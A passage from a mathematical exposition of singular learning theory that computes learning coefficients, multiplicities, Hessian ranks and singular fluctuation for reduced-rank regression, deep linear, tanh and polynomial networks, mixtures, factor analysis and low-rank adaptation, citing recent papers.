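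The entry 1 lets us clear its row and column in A′. After a change of coordinates, the entries of BA′ generate the same ideal as the N entries of a vector b₁ together with the entries of a smaller product B₂A₂, which has one input and one hidden unit fewer. Hence K is comparable to

u²(‖b₁‖² + ‖B₂A₂‖²).

Next we blow up the set where b₁ = 0 and A₂ = 0. N + (H − 1)(M − 1) coordinates vanish on this set, and the bracket vanishes to second order there, so the new ratio is half that number. In some patches, an entry of b₁ becomes the new coordinate and the remaining bracket is never zero, so the calculation is finished there. In the others, an entry of A₂ becomes 1 after we divide out the new coordinate. We use that 1 to clear another row and column, and repeat.

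After j rounds of clearing, the next blow-up involves jN + (H − j)(M − j) coordinates. The smallest ratio is therefore

λ₀(M, H, N) = ½ × the minimum of jN + (H − j)(M − j),

where j runs from 0 to the smaller of H and M. The exceptional hypersurfaces meet at a common point, so m is the number of values of j that attain the minimum. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, use the same minimum to express λ when H is less than both M and N.

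The parity rule follows from this expression, which is quadratic in j and smallest at j = (M + H − N)/2. For balanced widths, this lowest point lies in the allowed range. If M + H + N is even, it is an integer, so a single j attains the minimum. If the sum is odd, the two nearest integers both attain the minimum, so m = 2. Each is 1/2 away from the lowest point, which raises the minimum by 1/4 and λ₀ by 1/8. For unbalanced widths, the lowest point is outside the range, so the minimum is at an endpoint and m = 1.

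Geometrically, j is the rank of A. The matrices A of rank j satisfy (H − j)(M − j) independent equations, and making B vanish on the image of A requires another jN equations. So the set of solutions in which A has rank j has codimension jN + (H − j)(M − j), and λ₀ is half the smallest of these codimensions over j. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) shows that the irreducible components of the solution set for a rank-r matrix correspond one to one to those of the reduced problem with a zero matrix.

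Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, calculates λ at nonsingular points of a solution set, which gives an upper bound on the global value. For reduced-rank regression, this bound is exact at a typical point on the component of smallest codimension. The singular points where components meet can raise m, but they do not lower λ further.

### Why the Newton polyhedron fails

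For the network with M = H = N = 2 and true function zero, the successive blow-ups involve 4, 3 and 4 coordinates. The ratios are 2, 3/2 and 2, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. The Newton polyhedron gives λ = 2 instead.

We can derive this prediction from two rules that Ferry and colleagues quote for functions of separate sets of variables. For a sum of nonnegative functions, the λ values add and the multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1. For a product, λ is the smaller of the two values, and if they are equal, the multiplicities add.

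Let b_k be the kth column of B and a_k the kth row of A, which are the outgoing and incoming weights of hidden unit k. K has the same polyhedron as

‖a₁‖²‖b₁‖² + ‖a₂‖²‖b₂‖².

Each of the four squared lengths has λ = 1, so each product has λ = 1 and m = 2. The sum of the products has λ = 2 and m = 3, so the polyhedron gives the wrong value for both invariants. Blowing up the origin also gives a ratio of 8/4 = 2, because K has order 4 in 8 variables. Shirodkar reports that repeatedly blowing up the origin never gives a value below 2.

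The prediction fails because the two hidden units can cancel each other. For example, if both rows of A are (1, 1) and both rows of B are (1, −1), then BA = 0 although all eight weights are nonzero. The polyhedron's prediction is reliable under Lin's nondegeneracy condition, which requires the part of K on each compact face to have no singular point with all coordinates nonzero. Here all the terms of K have degree 4, so they lie on a single face, and the example violates the condition because it is a singular point of K with all coordinates nonzero.

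This solution is a rotation of a simpler one in which only the first hidden unit has incoming weights and only the second has outgoing weights. Rotating the hidden layer by R replaces A with RA and B with BRᵀ, which leaves BA unchanged. The polyhedron accounts for the solutions aligned with the hidden units, but rotating each of these gives a continuous family of solutions in which the units' contributions cancel.

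Shirodkar repairs the method by removing the rotation before drawing the polyhedron. The singular value decomposition writes A as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ 0. Let β₁ and β₂ be the columns of BU. Since Vᵀ does not change the sum of squared entries,

K = σ₁²‖β₁‖² + σ₂²‖β₂‖².

This has no cross terms, so cancellation is impossible. The change of coordinates has the Jacobian σ₁² − σ₂², up to factors that do not matter here. Setting σ₂ = σ₁t turns the volume element into σ₁³(1 − t²) dσ₁ dt dβ₁ dβ₂, and

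K = σ₁²(‖β₁‖² + t²‖β₂‖²).

The factor σ₁² has the ratio (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In the bracket, ‖β₁‖² contributes 1 and t²‖β₂‖² contributes 1/2, the smaller of 1/2 and 1, for a total of 3/2. The product rule then gives λ = 3/2 and m = 1, which agrees with the blow-ups. The factor 1 − t² vanishes only when σ₁ = σ₂, and near such points the local λ is at least 2.

Shirodkar's procedure works for any widths when the network has two or three weight matrices. In his tests, it agreed with the known formulas on a grid of small networks, including the one with three units in every layer, for which λ = 7/2 and m = 2. It also agreed with Monte Carlo estimates of the volume in cases where the original polyhedron gives the wrong answer.

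The error in the polyhedron's bound grows with the width. For n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, with n even and true function zero, the exact λ is 3n²/8, the bound is n²/2, and half the parameter count is n². *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) plots the same three quantities for reduced-rank regression. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), which also covers deeper linear networks, Aoyagi gives degenerate Newton polyhedra as one reason learning coefficients are hard to calculate.

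### Six ways to compute zero

The values λ = 3/2 and m = 1 belong to the 2-2-2 network as a whole. We can classify the parameters in its solution set by the ranks of A and B. If BA = 0, the two ranks sum to at most 2, so the possible pairs (rank A, rank B) are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2).

Suppose first that A is invertible. Then B = 0, and near this solution we can use the four entries of BA as coordinates in place of the entries of B. K is the sum of their squares, so λ = 2 and m = 1. The same argument applies when B is invertible and A = 0. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) constructs such coordinates for an invertible B and any true matrix the model can represent.

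Now suppose that A has rank 1. In suitable coordinates, its top left entry is 1 and the others are zero. For nearby matrices, we use the top left entry to clear the rest of its row and column. This turns A into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and d, where d is zero exactly when A still has rank 1. B absorbs the operations on the hidden layer. If b₁ and b₂ now denote its new columns, the columns of BA are b₁ and db₂, and K is comparable to

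‖b₁‖² + d²‖b₂‖².

If B has rank 1, then b₁ = 0 and b₂ ≠ 0 at the solution. The factor ‖b₂‖² is positive nearby, so K behaves like ‖b₁‖² + d², a sum of three squares. This gives λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

If B = 0, then b₂ = 0. The two entries of b₁ still contribute 1 to λ. In the other term, d² has λ = 1/2 and ‖b₂‖² has λ = 1, so their product contributes 1/2. The total is again λ = 3/2 with m = 1, although K is no longer a sum of three squares. Exchanging A and B gives the same values for (0,1).

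| (rank A, rank B) | How the network computes zero | λ | m | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Both layers are off | 3/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | The first layer transmits one combination of inputs; the second is off | 3/2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) | The first layer is off; the second would transmit one hidden direction | 3/2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1) | Both layers are on, but B maps the output of A to zero | 3/2 | 1 | 3 |
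| (2,0) | The first layer transmits everything; the second is off | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (0,2) | The first layer is off; the second would transmit everything | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The learning coefficient separates the last two patterns from the others. The posterior odds of a neighbourhood of a (1,1) solution against one of a (2,0) solution grow like n^(1/2), which is a factor of 100 at n = 10,000. But the first four patterns, which include both layers off and both layers on with mismatched directions, have the same λ and m, so their posterior masses differ only by factors that do not grow with n.

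The solution set has three components: A = 0, B = 0, and the pairs in which both matrices have rank at most 1 and BA = 0. All three pass through (0,0), two pass through each (1,0) or (0,1) solution, and one passes through each of the others. The component with both ranks at most 1 has codimension 3, contains all the solutions with λ = 3/2, and determines that value. The other two components have codimension 4.

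For a true matrix of rank 1, the 2-2-2 network has only three patterns, (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2). All three have λ = 2, but m separates (1,1) from the other two. At (1,1), both layers use one hidden direction and are zero in the other. The unused direction contributes a term like a²b² near a = b = 0, which gives m = 2. At (2,1) and (1,2), one of the two layers is invertible and m = 1.

### What the Hessian rank adds

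The Hessian rank counts the independent first-order changes in BA. If A and B have ranks a and b, small changes dA and dB alter the product by B dA + dB A. To first order, they cannot create a map from inputs that A sends to zero to outputs outside the image of B. Such maps have (M − a)(N − b) dimensions, so

Hessian rank = MN − (M − a)(N − b) = Na + Mb − ab.

With M = N = 2, this gives the last column of the table. The Hessian rank is an invariant that divides the four patterns with λ = 3/2 into three groups: (0,0) alone, (1,1) alone, and (1,0) together with (0,1).

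Muta and Imaizumi prove that the Hessian rank is at most 2λ at any local minimum of the expected loss. Around such a point, one can choose coordinates in which the excess loss is ‖u‖² + R(v), where u has as many entries as the Hessian has nonzero eigenvalues and R is nonnegative. Dropping R makes the function smaller, so it cannot raise λ, and the remaining ‖u‖² has λ equal to half the Hessian rank. In the 2-2-2 network, the bound is an equality at (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2), which are regular points. At the other three patterns, λ is greater than half the Hessian rank because of R.

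Muta and Imaizumi compared three solutions of a larger problem, with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and a true matrix of rank 1. In the first solution, A and B both have rank 1. In the second, A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Both solutions have λ = 7, but their Hessian ranks, 12 and 14, distinguish them. In the third, A has rank 2 and B has rank 1, which gives λ = 21/2 and a Hessian rank of 21. The numerically computed eigenvalues satisfied the bound at all three solutions.

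In the 2-2-2 network, no invariant of K can separate (1,0) from (0,1). Replacing A with Bᵀ and B with Aᵀ turns BA into its transpose, which has the same sum of squared entries. This smooth change of coordinates therefore preserves K = ‖BA‖² and swaps the two patterns, so K has the same germ at both, up to this change of coordinates. If the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, a linear change of A first restores K to this form. The patterns still describe different states of the network, since the first layer is nonzero in one and zero in the other.

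This symmetry depends on the equal numbers of inputs and outputs. If the network has three outputs instead of two, (1,0) and (0,1) both have λ = 2, but their Hessian ranks are 3 and 2, and their multiplicities are m = 1 and m = 2, respectively. The component A = 0 then has codimension 4, the same as the component where both ranks are at most 1. Both components contain (0,1), but only the second contains (1,0).

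The Hessian rank is easy to calculate from these formulas but harder to measure in a nonlinear network. Muta and Imaizumi computed Hessian eigenvalues for networks with GELU activations, a smooth variant of ReLU, at several parameters that give the zero function. The eigenvalues decayed gradually toward zero, so it was difficult to decide how many to count as nonzero.

### Singular fluctuation at two of the patterns

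The singular fluctuation ν also differs between (1,1) and (1,0). A (1,1) solution is a regular point with three independent directions leaving the solution set, so ν tends to 3/2 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

At (1,0), K is comparable to ‖b₁‖² + d²‖b₂‖². The two entries of b₁ act like the means of two Gaussians and contribute 1 to ν. The remaining outputs, db₂, are those of the network with one input weight and two output weights, for which ν is about 0.70 at the origin, so the total is about 1.70. Near either solution, Bayes prediction has an expected error of 1.5/n on new data, but the expected training error is −1.5/n at (1,1) and about −1.90/n at (1,0).

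Like the 0.70, the figure of 1.70 depends on the shape of the neighbourhood, whereas the Hessian ranks of 3 and 2 do not.

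## Exact results for other models

Reduced-rank regression is the best understood layered model, but mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for a growing number of others. Most of these results give λ, many also give m, and very few give ν.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, so reduced-rank regression is the case L = 2. Aoyagi gives λ and m for all widths H₁, …, H_{L+1} (listed from output to input) and every rank r of the true matrix.

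Let M_s = H_s − r. The formula uses only the narrowest layers. Choose ℓ + 1 layers whose M_s have sum T, so that ℓM_s ≤ T for every chosen layer and ℓM_s > T for every other layer. Let Q be the sum of the chosen M_s², let M be T/ℓ rounded up, and let a = T − (M − 1)ℓ. Then

λ = r(H₁ + H_{L+1} − r)/2 + (Ma + (M − 1)T − Q)/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

If some layer has width r, only the first term of λ remains and m = 1. Adding a bias to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs and leaves m unchanged.

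For three 2 × 2 matrices and a true matrix of zero, every M_s is 2, so ℓ = 3, T = 8, Q = 16, M = 3 and a = 2. This gives λ = 3/2 and m = 3. Two 2 × 2 matrices also have λ = 3/2, but with m = 1. For L matrices of size n × n and a true matrix of zero, when L is at least n, the formula simplifies to λ = n(n + 1)/4 and m = n(L − n) + 1, so extra layers raise m but no longer lower λ.

The value m = 3 occurs at the point where all three matrices are zero. At a typical solution with λ = 3/2, two of the matrices have rank 1 and the third is invertible. The product is zero because the image of the first rank-1 matrix lies in the kernel of the product of the matrices applied after it. Any two layers can have the rank-1 matrices, which gives three kinds of solution. All three are regular points with the same λ, so we cannot tell which layers lose information from any invariant of K near these points.

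Aoyagi extends the result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units by dividing the input space into regions where the same units are active, so that the network is linear on each region. The hidden units fall into groups, and each group contributes the λ of a linear network with one extra input for the bias. The values of λ add, as do those of m − 1. A softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, is unchanged when the same number is added to every score. Only differences between scores affect K, so the calculation uses one fewer output.

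### A counting rule for three-layer networks

Suppose a network with one input, one output and H hidden units computes a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x), and the true function is zero. The Taylor coefficient of x^k is proportional to a₁b₁^k + … + a_H b_H^k for odd k and zero for even k. K is comparable to the sum of the squares of these expressions. The powers b_i^k form a Vandermonde matrix, so Aoyagi calls such singularities Vandermonde-type. They also occur in mixtures of normal distributions, where the a_i are the mixing weights and the b_i are the component means.

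Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound on λ at singular points of these networks. The bound uses the spare hidden units, those that the true function does not need, and the independent Taylor coefficients, each of which has an order in the incoming weights. We count the coefficients from the lowest order up, keeping the sum of their orders within the number of incoming weights of the spare units. If the last coefficient would exceed that limit, we count only the fraction that fits. The count also cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights of the spare units. Then 2λ is at most the rank of the Fisher matrix plus this count.

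The proof blows up the point where the spare units' incoming weights are zero. In the new coordinate t, a coefficient of order k becomes t^k times a linear function of the outgoing weights. Where these linear functions are independent, they can serve as coordinates c₁, c₂, …, and K is comparable to a sum of terms t^(2k)c_j². Further blow-ups give ratios, the smallest of which is the number in the shopping rule.

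The bound is exact if the linear functions are independent for every nonzero choice of incoming weights. In that case, m depends on a list of the smallest items, up to the limit set by the outgoing weights. If the capacity equals the total size of all listed items up to some size, then m = 2. Otherwise m = 1. Independence fails when two hidden units have the same incoming weights, so for several units the argument gives only an upper bound.

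For tanh with one input and one output, there is one item of each size 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the sizes of the first i items total i². A limit of 100 allows exactly ten items, which gives λ = 5 for a network with 100 hidden units and a true function of zero, compared with 100 for half the parameter count. Kurumadani notes that the rule agrees with Aoyagi's earlier exact values for networks with one input. With several inputs, the rule can overestimate λ. For square reduced-rank regression, it gives the same overestimate as the Newton polyhedron.

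The rule also covers polynomial activations when the true function is zero. For a single hidden unit with a squaring activation, N inputs and M outputs, K is comparable to ‖a‖²‖b‖⁴. The bound is then exact, with λ = min(M/2, N/4), and m = 2 if N = 2M and 1 otherwise. Cullen and colleagues derive λ for larger shallow quadratic networks in their 2026 study of grokking, the delayed generalisation of a network that has already fitted its training data.

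### Silent units and copied units

Kurumadani applies the rule to two kinds of solution of the same task. The true function needs H* tanh units, and the network, again with one input and one output, has some spare ones. In the first kind, all the weights of the spare units are zero. In the second, each spare unit has the same incoming weight as one of the true units and an outgoing weight of zero.

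At the second solution, the copying one, the effects have orders 2, 3, 4 and so on. Order 1 is missing because changing the true unit's own incoming weight already produces that effect. The copying solution gives the smaller bound on λ for up to eight spare units, and the silent solution gives the smaller bound for ten or more. With nine spare units, both bounds equal H* + 3/2 because each solution accounts for exactly three effects, of orders 1, 3 and 5 at the silent solution and 2, 3 and 4 at the copying solution.

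These values are exact. Kurumadani reports that the smaller of the two bounds equals the known learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the least value any local λ can take, and neither λ here can exceed it. Both solutions also have the same Hessian rank, 2H*. The rule for m does not apply because its independence condition fails, though it would otherwise give 2 at both solutions.

The solution sets near the two solutions do differ. Near the silent solution, the set is a union of flat pieces. On each piece, some spare units have an incoming weight of zero, and the others form groups whose incoming weights are equal up to sign and whose outputs cancel. Near the copying solution, there is no choice of sign, and one group contains the true unit. Counting the groupings gives 1,832,224 pieces through the silent solution and 115,975 through the copying solution, all of the same dimension.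 A smooth change of coordinates cannot change the number of pieces, so K has different germs at the two solutions even though λ is equal.

### Semi-regular models and mixtures

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a formula for models that narrowly fail to be regular. Suppose that r of the d parameters have linearly independent first-order effects on the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose also that the other d − r parameters have no effect of their own below order k. If their combined effect at order k is nonzero in every direction and independent of the r first-order effects, then

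λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k) and m = 1.

Each of the r parameters counts as one, and each of the others counts as 1/k. The solution is isolated under these conditions. If the effect at order k vanishes in some direction, the blow-ups leave part of the singularity unresolved, and the ratio is only an upper bound.

Kurumadani's example is an equal mixture of two binomial distributions, each counting successes in two trials. The true distribution is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. The parameter θ₁ shifts the average success probability, while θ₂ separates the components, and its effects on them cancel to first order. The expansion begins K = θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ + …, so d = 2, r = 1, k = 2 and λ = 3/4.

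An equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ + δ and μ − δ behaves in the same way when the true distribution is a single normal. Moving the means apart increases the overall variance by δ², so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. The mean contributes 1/2 to ν, and δ² contributes about 0.173, as in the model with a squared parameter, so ν is about 0.67.

If the mixing weight can vary too, the model can also fit a single normal by giving one component weight zero and an arbitrary mean. Near such a solution, λ = 1, so the learning coefficient distinguishes solutions with merged components from those with an empty component.

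### Models with hidden variables

A naive Bayes model with two classes assumes that n observed features are independent within each class. Take binary features, and let t be the probability of the first class, μ_i the overall probability of feature i, and δ_i the difference between the two classes' probabilities of it. The covariance of features i and j is t(1 − t)δ_iδ_j, and the higher-order dependences are multiples of such terms. If the features are truly independent, with probabilities μ_i*, then K is comparable to

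Σ(μ_i − μ_i*)² + t²(1 − t)² Σ_{i<j} δ_i²δ_j².

With two features, this expression resembles the chain of weights, and every solution has λ = 3/2. The multiplicity m is the number of zeros among t(1 − t), δ₁ and δ₂. It is 1 if both classes are in use and differ in one feature, 2 if both are in use and identical, and 3 if they are identical and one is empty.

If one class is empty and differs from the other in both features, m is again 1. Because t cannot be negative, the covariance near this solution can move away from zero in only one direction. Averaging the variance of the resulting truncated Gaussian gives a contribution to ν of about 0.20 instead of 0.50, so ν is about 1.20. When both classes are in use and differ in one feature, λ and m are the same but ν is about 1.50.

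With n ≥ 3 features, λ is (n + 1)/2 if one class is empty and the classes differ in at least three features, and 3n/4 if the classes are nonempty and identical. A restricted Boltzmann machine has binary hidden units that are connected to the visible units but not to one another. With one hidden unit and bounded weights, the machine is the same two-class model, except that neither class can be empty. It therefore has λ = 3n/4 and m = 1 for independent data when n ≥ 3.

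Larger models of these kinds need separate proofs. Aoyagi cites exact values for restricted Boltzmann machines, Rusakov and Geiger's results for naive Bayes networks, and Zwiernik's results for directed trees with hidden variables.

For factor analysis, Drton and colleagues prove that a model with p measured variables and k factors has

λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4 and m = 1

at a generic covariance matrix with r ≤ k true factors. For six variables and two factors, λ is 6, 7.25 and 8.5 for r = 0, 1 and 2. With k = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives 3p/4, as for the one-unit Boltzmann machine. This is no coincidence, because the covariances in a one-factor model are also products of one number per variable.

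The "generic" condition is needed because λ depends on how many variables the true factor affects. In the one-factor model with one true factor, λ = p if the factor affects at least three variables. If it affects only two, K is a sum of 2p − 1 squares in suitable coordinates, so λ = p − 1/2.

### Any polynomial in two variables

The algorithm by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues finds λ at the origin for any K that is comparable to a polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The diagonal enters the Newton polygon at (t, t). As long as an edge of the polygon has a root b with multiplicity greater than t, the algorithm substitutes y + bx^p for y, with p set by the slope of the edge. Once no edge has such a root, λ = 1/t.

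The substitutions never end for K = ((1 − x)y − x)², which vanishes on the smooth curve y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + …. Each substitution removes one term of the series. The successive values of 1/t are 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8, which approach the correct λ = 1/2 without reaching it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that an offending root that persists up to their degree bound, which is 5 here, persists forever. The algorithm then returns 1/2, the reciprocal of the root's multiplicity.

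The method has been applied to networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in all L layers. The matrix has θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂² on its diagonal and θ₁² in both off-diagonal entries. With a squaring activation between layers and a true function equal to zero, λ is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 for L = 1 to 5.

For one layer, K is comparable to (θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴. The Newton polygon in these coordinates would give λ = 1, but the polynomial on its edge, (θ₁ + θ₂)², has a double root. Substituting θ₂ − θ₁ for θ₂ removes the double root, and the new polygon gives λ = 3/4.

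A scaling argument explains the other values. Let u = θ₁ + θ₂, and scale θ₁ by s and u by s². Areas then scale by s³, and to leading order every entry of the matrix scales by s². Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the output scales by s^(2(2^L − 1)) and K scales by the square of that. The ratio of the area exponent to the K exponent is 3/(4(2^L − 1)), which matches all five computed values. The calculation for L = 5 took 220 seconds, more than two thirds of which went to expanding the polynomial.

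The method also applies away from the origin. If only one factor of the polynomial vanishes at a smooth point of the solution set, and that factor occurs j times, then λ = 1/j there. The finitely many remaining points can each be moved to the origin. Points with irrational coordinates would need an extension of the algorithm.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation trains only the product BA inside a frozen network. Ferry and colleagues approximate the network by its first-order response to BA. The frozen layers may make some changes in BA invisible, meaning they don't affect the output. If every nonzero invisible change has rank greater than the sum of the adapter's rank and the true update's rank, then λ and m are the same as in reduced-rank regression. Otherwise, λ at a solution is half the number of independent first-order changes in BA that affect the output, plus the λ of a smaller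 singularity.

In one of their examples, the update is a 3 × 3 matrix, the adapter has rank 2, and the true update has rank 1. Changing the update along any of three independent directions does not affect the linearised network's outputs. Among the matrices that differ from the true update only in these directions, those of rank at most 2 form three planes. Two of these planes meet at the true update, where λ = 3 and m = 2, and all three meet at another matrix, where λ = 3 and m = 3. The multiplicity m therefore distinguishes two updates that have the same λ and give identical outputs in the linearised network.

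### Which values are known

The table collects values for the smallest instance, or the simplest family, of each model. A dash means that no exact value is available.

| Model and true distribution | λ | m | ν | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L linear layers of width n ≤ L; zero | n(n + 1)/4 | n(L − n) + 1 | – | Aoyagi resolves the matrix product. |
| H tanh units, one input and output; zero | (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2), with i = √H rounded down | 1 or 2 | 1/2 for H = 1 | Blow-ups of the incoming weights give λ; the quasi-regular theorem gives ν. |
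| Equal mixture of two normals; one normal | 3/4 | 1 | 0.67 | The semi-regular formula gives λ; numerical integration gives ν. |
| Boltzmann machine, one hidden and n ≥ 3 visible units; independent | 3n/4 | 1 | – | The Newton polyhedron is exact for products of weights. |
| Naive Bayes, two classes and two features; independent | 3/2 | 3 | 3/2 | The quasi-regular theorem applies to the covariance. |
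| Factor analysis; r generic factors | (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4 | 1 | λ if r = k | Drton and colleagues blow up linear subspaces. |
| Low-rank adaptation, 3 × 3 example | 3 | 3 | – | Ferry and colleagues separate visible directions from a smaller singularity. |
| One quadratic unit, N inputs and M outputs; zero | smaller of M/2 and N/4 | 2 if N = 2M, otherwise 1 | – | Blowing up each weight vector gives one ratio. |
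| Repeated 2 × 2 matrix, squaring activation, depth L ≤ 5; zero | 3/(4(2^L − 1)) | – | – | Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues transform the Newton polygon. |

λ is known in every row and m in nearly all of them. The values of ν come from cases where it equals λ or from a model with a single squared parameter, and the formulas for wider and deeper networks have no counterpart for ν.

Most published formulas also take the true distribution as input and return the smallest λ on its whole solution set, so two networks that compute the same function receive the same number even if their local coefficients differ. Comparing such networks requires values at individual parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues provide these for two-parameter models, Ferry and colleagues for low-rank adaptation, Muta and Imaizumi for reduced-rank regression, and Cullen and colleagues for quadratic networks. Kurumadani's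 two papers give exact values or upper bounds at chosen points.

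## Theorems on what local geometry can separate

K takes the same form near any two regular solutions with equal λ, so no invariant of K can distinguish them. Theorems about polynomial networks and Turing machines show how often this limit applies and what can differ between solutions when it does not apply.

### The normal form at a regular point

Near a regular point the solution set is smooth, so we can choose coordinates (x, y) in which it is the set x = 0, where x has k entries. K and its first derivatives vanish there, so Taylor's theorem gives K = xᵀA(x, y)x, where A is a symmetric k × k matrix that depends smoothly on the point. A is positive definite because K grows quadratically in every direction that leaves the set.

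A positive definite matrix factors as A = RᵀR, where R is upper triangular, invertible and a smooth function of A. Setting u = R(x, y)x gives exactly

K = u₁² + … + u_k².

The pair (u, y) is a coordinate system near the point because the derivative of u with respect to x at x = 0 is the invertible matrix R.

The germ of K therefore depends only on the total number of parameters and k. Since k = 2λ, λ determines every other invariant of K there.

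### Good parameters of polynomial networks

In a polynomial network, each hidden neuron raises its input to a fixed power p, so the network's outputs are polynomials in its inputs. Graziani treats the coefficients Φ(w) of these polynomials as the mean of a Gaussian observation with noise variance σ². If u₀ is the true vector of coefficients, then K = ‖Φ(w) − u₀‖²/(2σ²).

Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t^p leaves the function unchanged. Every hidden neuron contributes one such symmetry. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

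Graziani calls a parameter full if every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, every hidden neuron is active, and no two neurons in a layer have proportional incoming weights. At a full parameter, the derivative of Φ has rank at most d. The parameter is good if the rank equals d, which means only the rescaling symmetries leave the function unchanged to first order.

The terms node and cusp, from plane curves, also apply to points of the function space. A function is a cusp if the derivative of Φ has less than its usual rank at some parameter for that function. It is a node if its parameters fall into separate pieces even when we treat parameters related by symmetry as the same. Neither property guarantees a singular point. The map t → t² from a line to a line makes every positive number a node, although the target line is smooth.

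Graziani's main theorem concerns functions that are not limits of functions computed by non-full parameters. If every real parameter for such a function is good, then

λ = d/2 and m = 1.

These are the values at a typical function of the network. The theorem assumes a compact parameter domain with a positive prior and at least one of the parameters in its interior.

The proof uses the constant rank theorem. A small change of parameters cannot lower the rank of the derivative, and the rank is already at its maximum, so it is constant nearby. The theorem then gives coordinates in which Φ sends (x₁, …, x_d, further coordinates) to (x₁, …, x_d, 0, …, 0). The change of coordinates in function space distorts distances by at most a constant factor, so K is comparable to x₁² + … + x_d².

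Graziani proves that if the rank at a full parameter in the interior drops to r < d, the local λ is at most (d + r)/4. The r directions that change the function to first order contribute 1/2 each to λ, and the other d − r, which change it only to second order or higher, contribute at most 1/4 each. The Hessian rank gives a lower bound of r/2. The mixture of two binomial distributions discussed earlier, with d = 2 and r = 1, has λ = 3/4, which equals the analogous upper bound.

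A cusp with such a parameter therefore lowers λ, but a node does not, because it arises from separate pieces of parameter space mapping to the same function. Each piece alone looks like a linear projection, so no invariant of the germ at one parameter depends on whether the other pieces exist.

### When networks have nodes and cusps

For high activation degrees, good parameters are the rule. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, prove that the derivative loses rank exactly at subnetworks, where some neuron is inactive or has incoming weights proportional to another's. Their proof uses Mason's theorem, a counterpart for polynomials of the abc conjecture in number theory. It requires

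p > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

where L is the number of weight matrices and D is the largest layer width after the input. For three 2 × 2 matrices, p must exceed 36. For three 10 × 10 matrices, it must exceed 72,900.

Kohn and colleagues also explain that, for sufficiently high degrees, the function determines the weights of a network without inactive or redundant neurons, up to rescaling and permutation. Computing the same function in a different way would require adding such neurons, so without them, two networks with the same function and equal λ cannot differ in method.

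The two-method network described earlier uses quadratic activations and relies on an identity in which one square is the sum of two others. Graziani explains that a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials rules out similar identities for higher powers. He extends the construction to wider and deeper networks with two consecutive squaring activations. For 19 architectures, exact computer arithmetic confirmed that the resulting function is a singular point of the function space.

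Depth is not essential, since Graziani gives an example with a single hidden layer of 14 neurons, three inputs, one output and activation degree 8. It uses a polynomial that can be written as a sum of eighth powers of 14 linear forms, with two entirely different sets of forms. He conjectures that, once redundant layers are merged, singular functions of this kind disappear above some activation degree that depends on the widths.

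The function space can also be singular because weights escape to infinity. Two neurons with outgoing weights 1/t and −1/t can compute ((a + tb)^p − a^p)/t, where a and b are linear functions of the input. As t tends to zero, this function converges to p a^(p−1) b, but the outgoing weights diverge. A compact parameter domain excludes such sequences, so they do not affect λ.

### Singular fluctuation at a node

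The singular fluctuation ν depends on how predictions vary over the posterior, so it might detect a node if the posterior covers both branches. We can test this on the earlier one-weight network (t² − 1)x₁ + t(t² − 1)x₂, which is the zero function at the regular points t = 1 and t = −1.

As t increases, the two coefficients change at rates (2, 2) near t = 1 and (−2, 2) near t = −1. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two branches are perpendicular in function space. The two rate vectors have the same length, so a uniform prior gives the branches equal weight.

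Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the components of the scaled sampling noise along the two branches. They are independent standard Gaussian variables. On the first branch, the likelihood at scaled distance s from the zero function is proportional to exp(−s²/2 + sZ₁), and its integral over s is proportional to exp(Z₁²/2). The posterior probability of the first branch is therefore

p₁ = exp(Z₁²/2) / (exp(Z₁²/2) + exp(Z₂²/2)).

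Within either branch, the posterior variance is 1. The posterior means of the branches are (Z₁, 0) and (0, Z₂), and switching between them adds more variance:

2ν = 1 + the average of p₁(1 − p₁)(Z₁² + Z₂²).

The average is about 0.35, so ν ≈ 0.675 for the whole posterior, compared with 1/2 near either parameter alone. A smaller angle between the branches brings ν closer to 1/2. Unequal prior weights also leave ν above 1/2, as long as both weights are positive.

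The same calculation applies to the network with two methods of computing (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². For each method, the functions reachable to first order form an eight-dimensional space. The two spaces, computed from Graziani's formulas, share seven dimensions. The two remaining directions are perpendicular if the outputs have independent noise of equal variance and flipping the sign of y leaves the input distribution unchanged. With equal weight on the two methods, ν ≈ 7/2 + 0.675, or about 4.18, whereas ν = 4 for either method alone.

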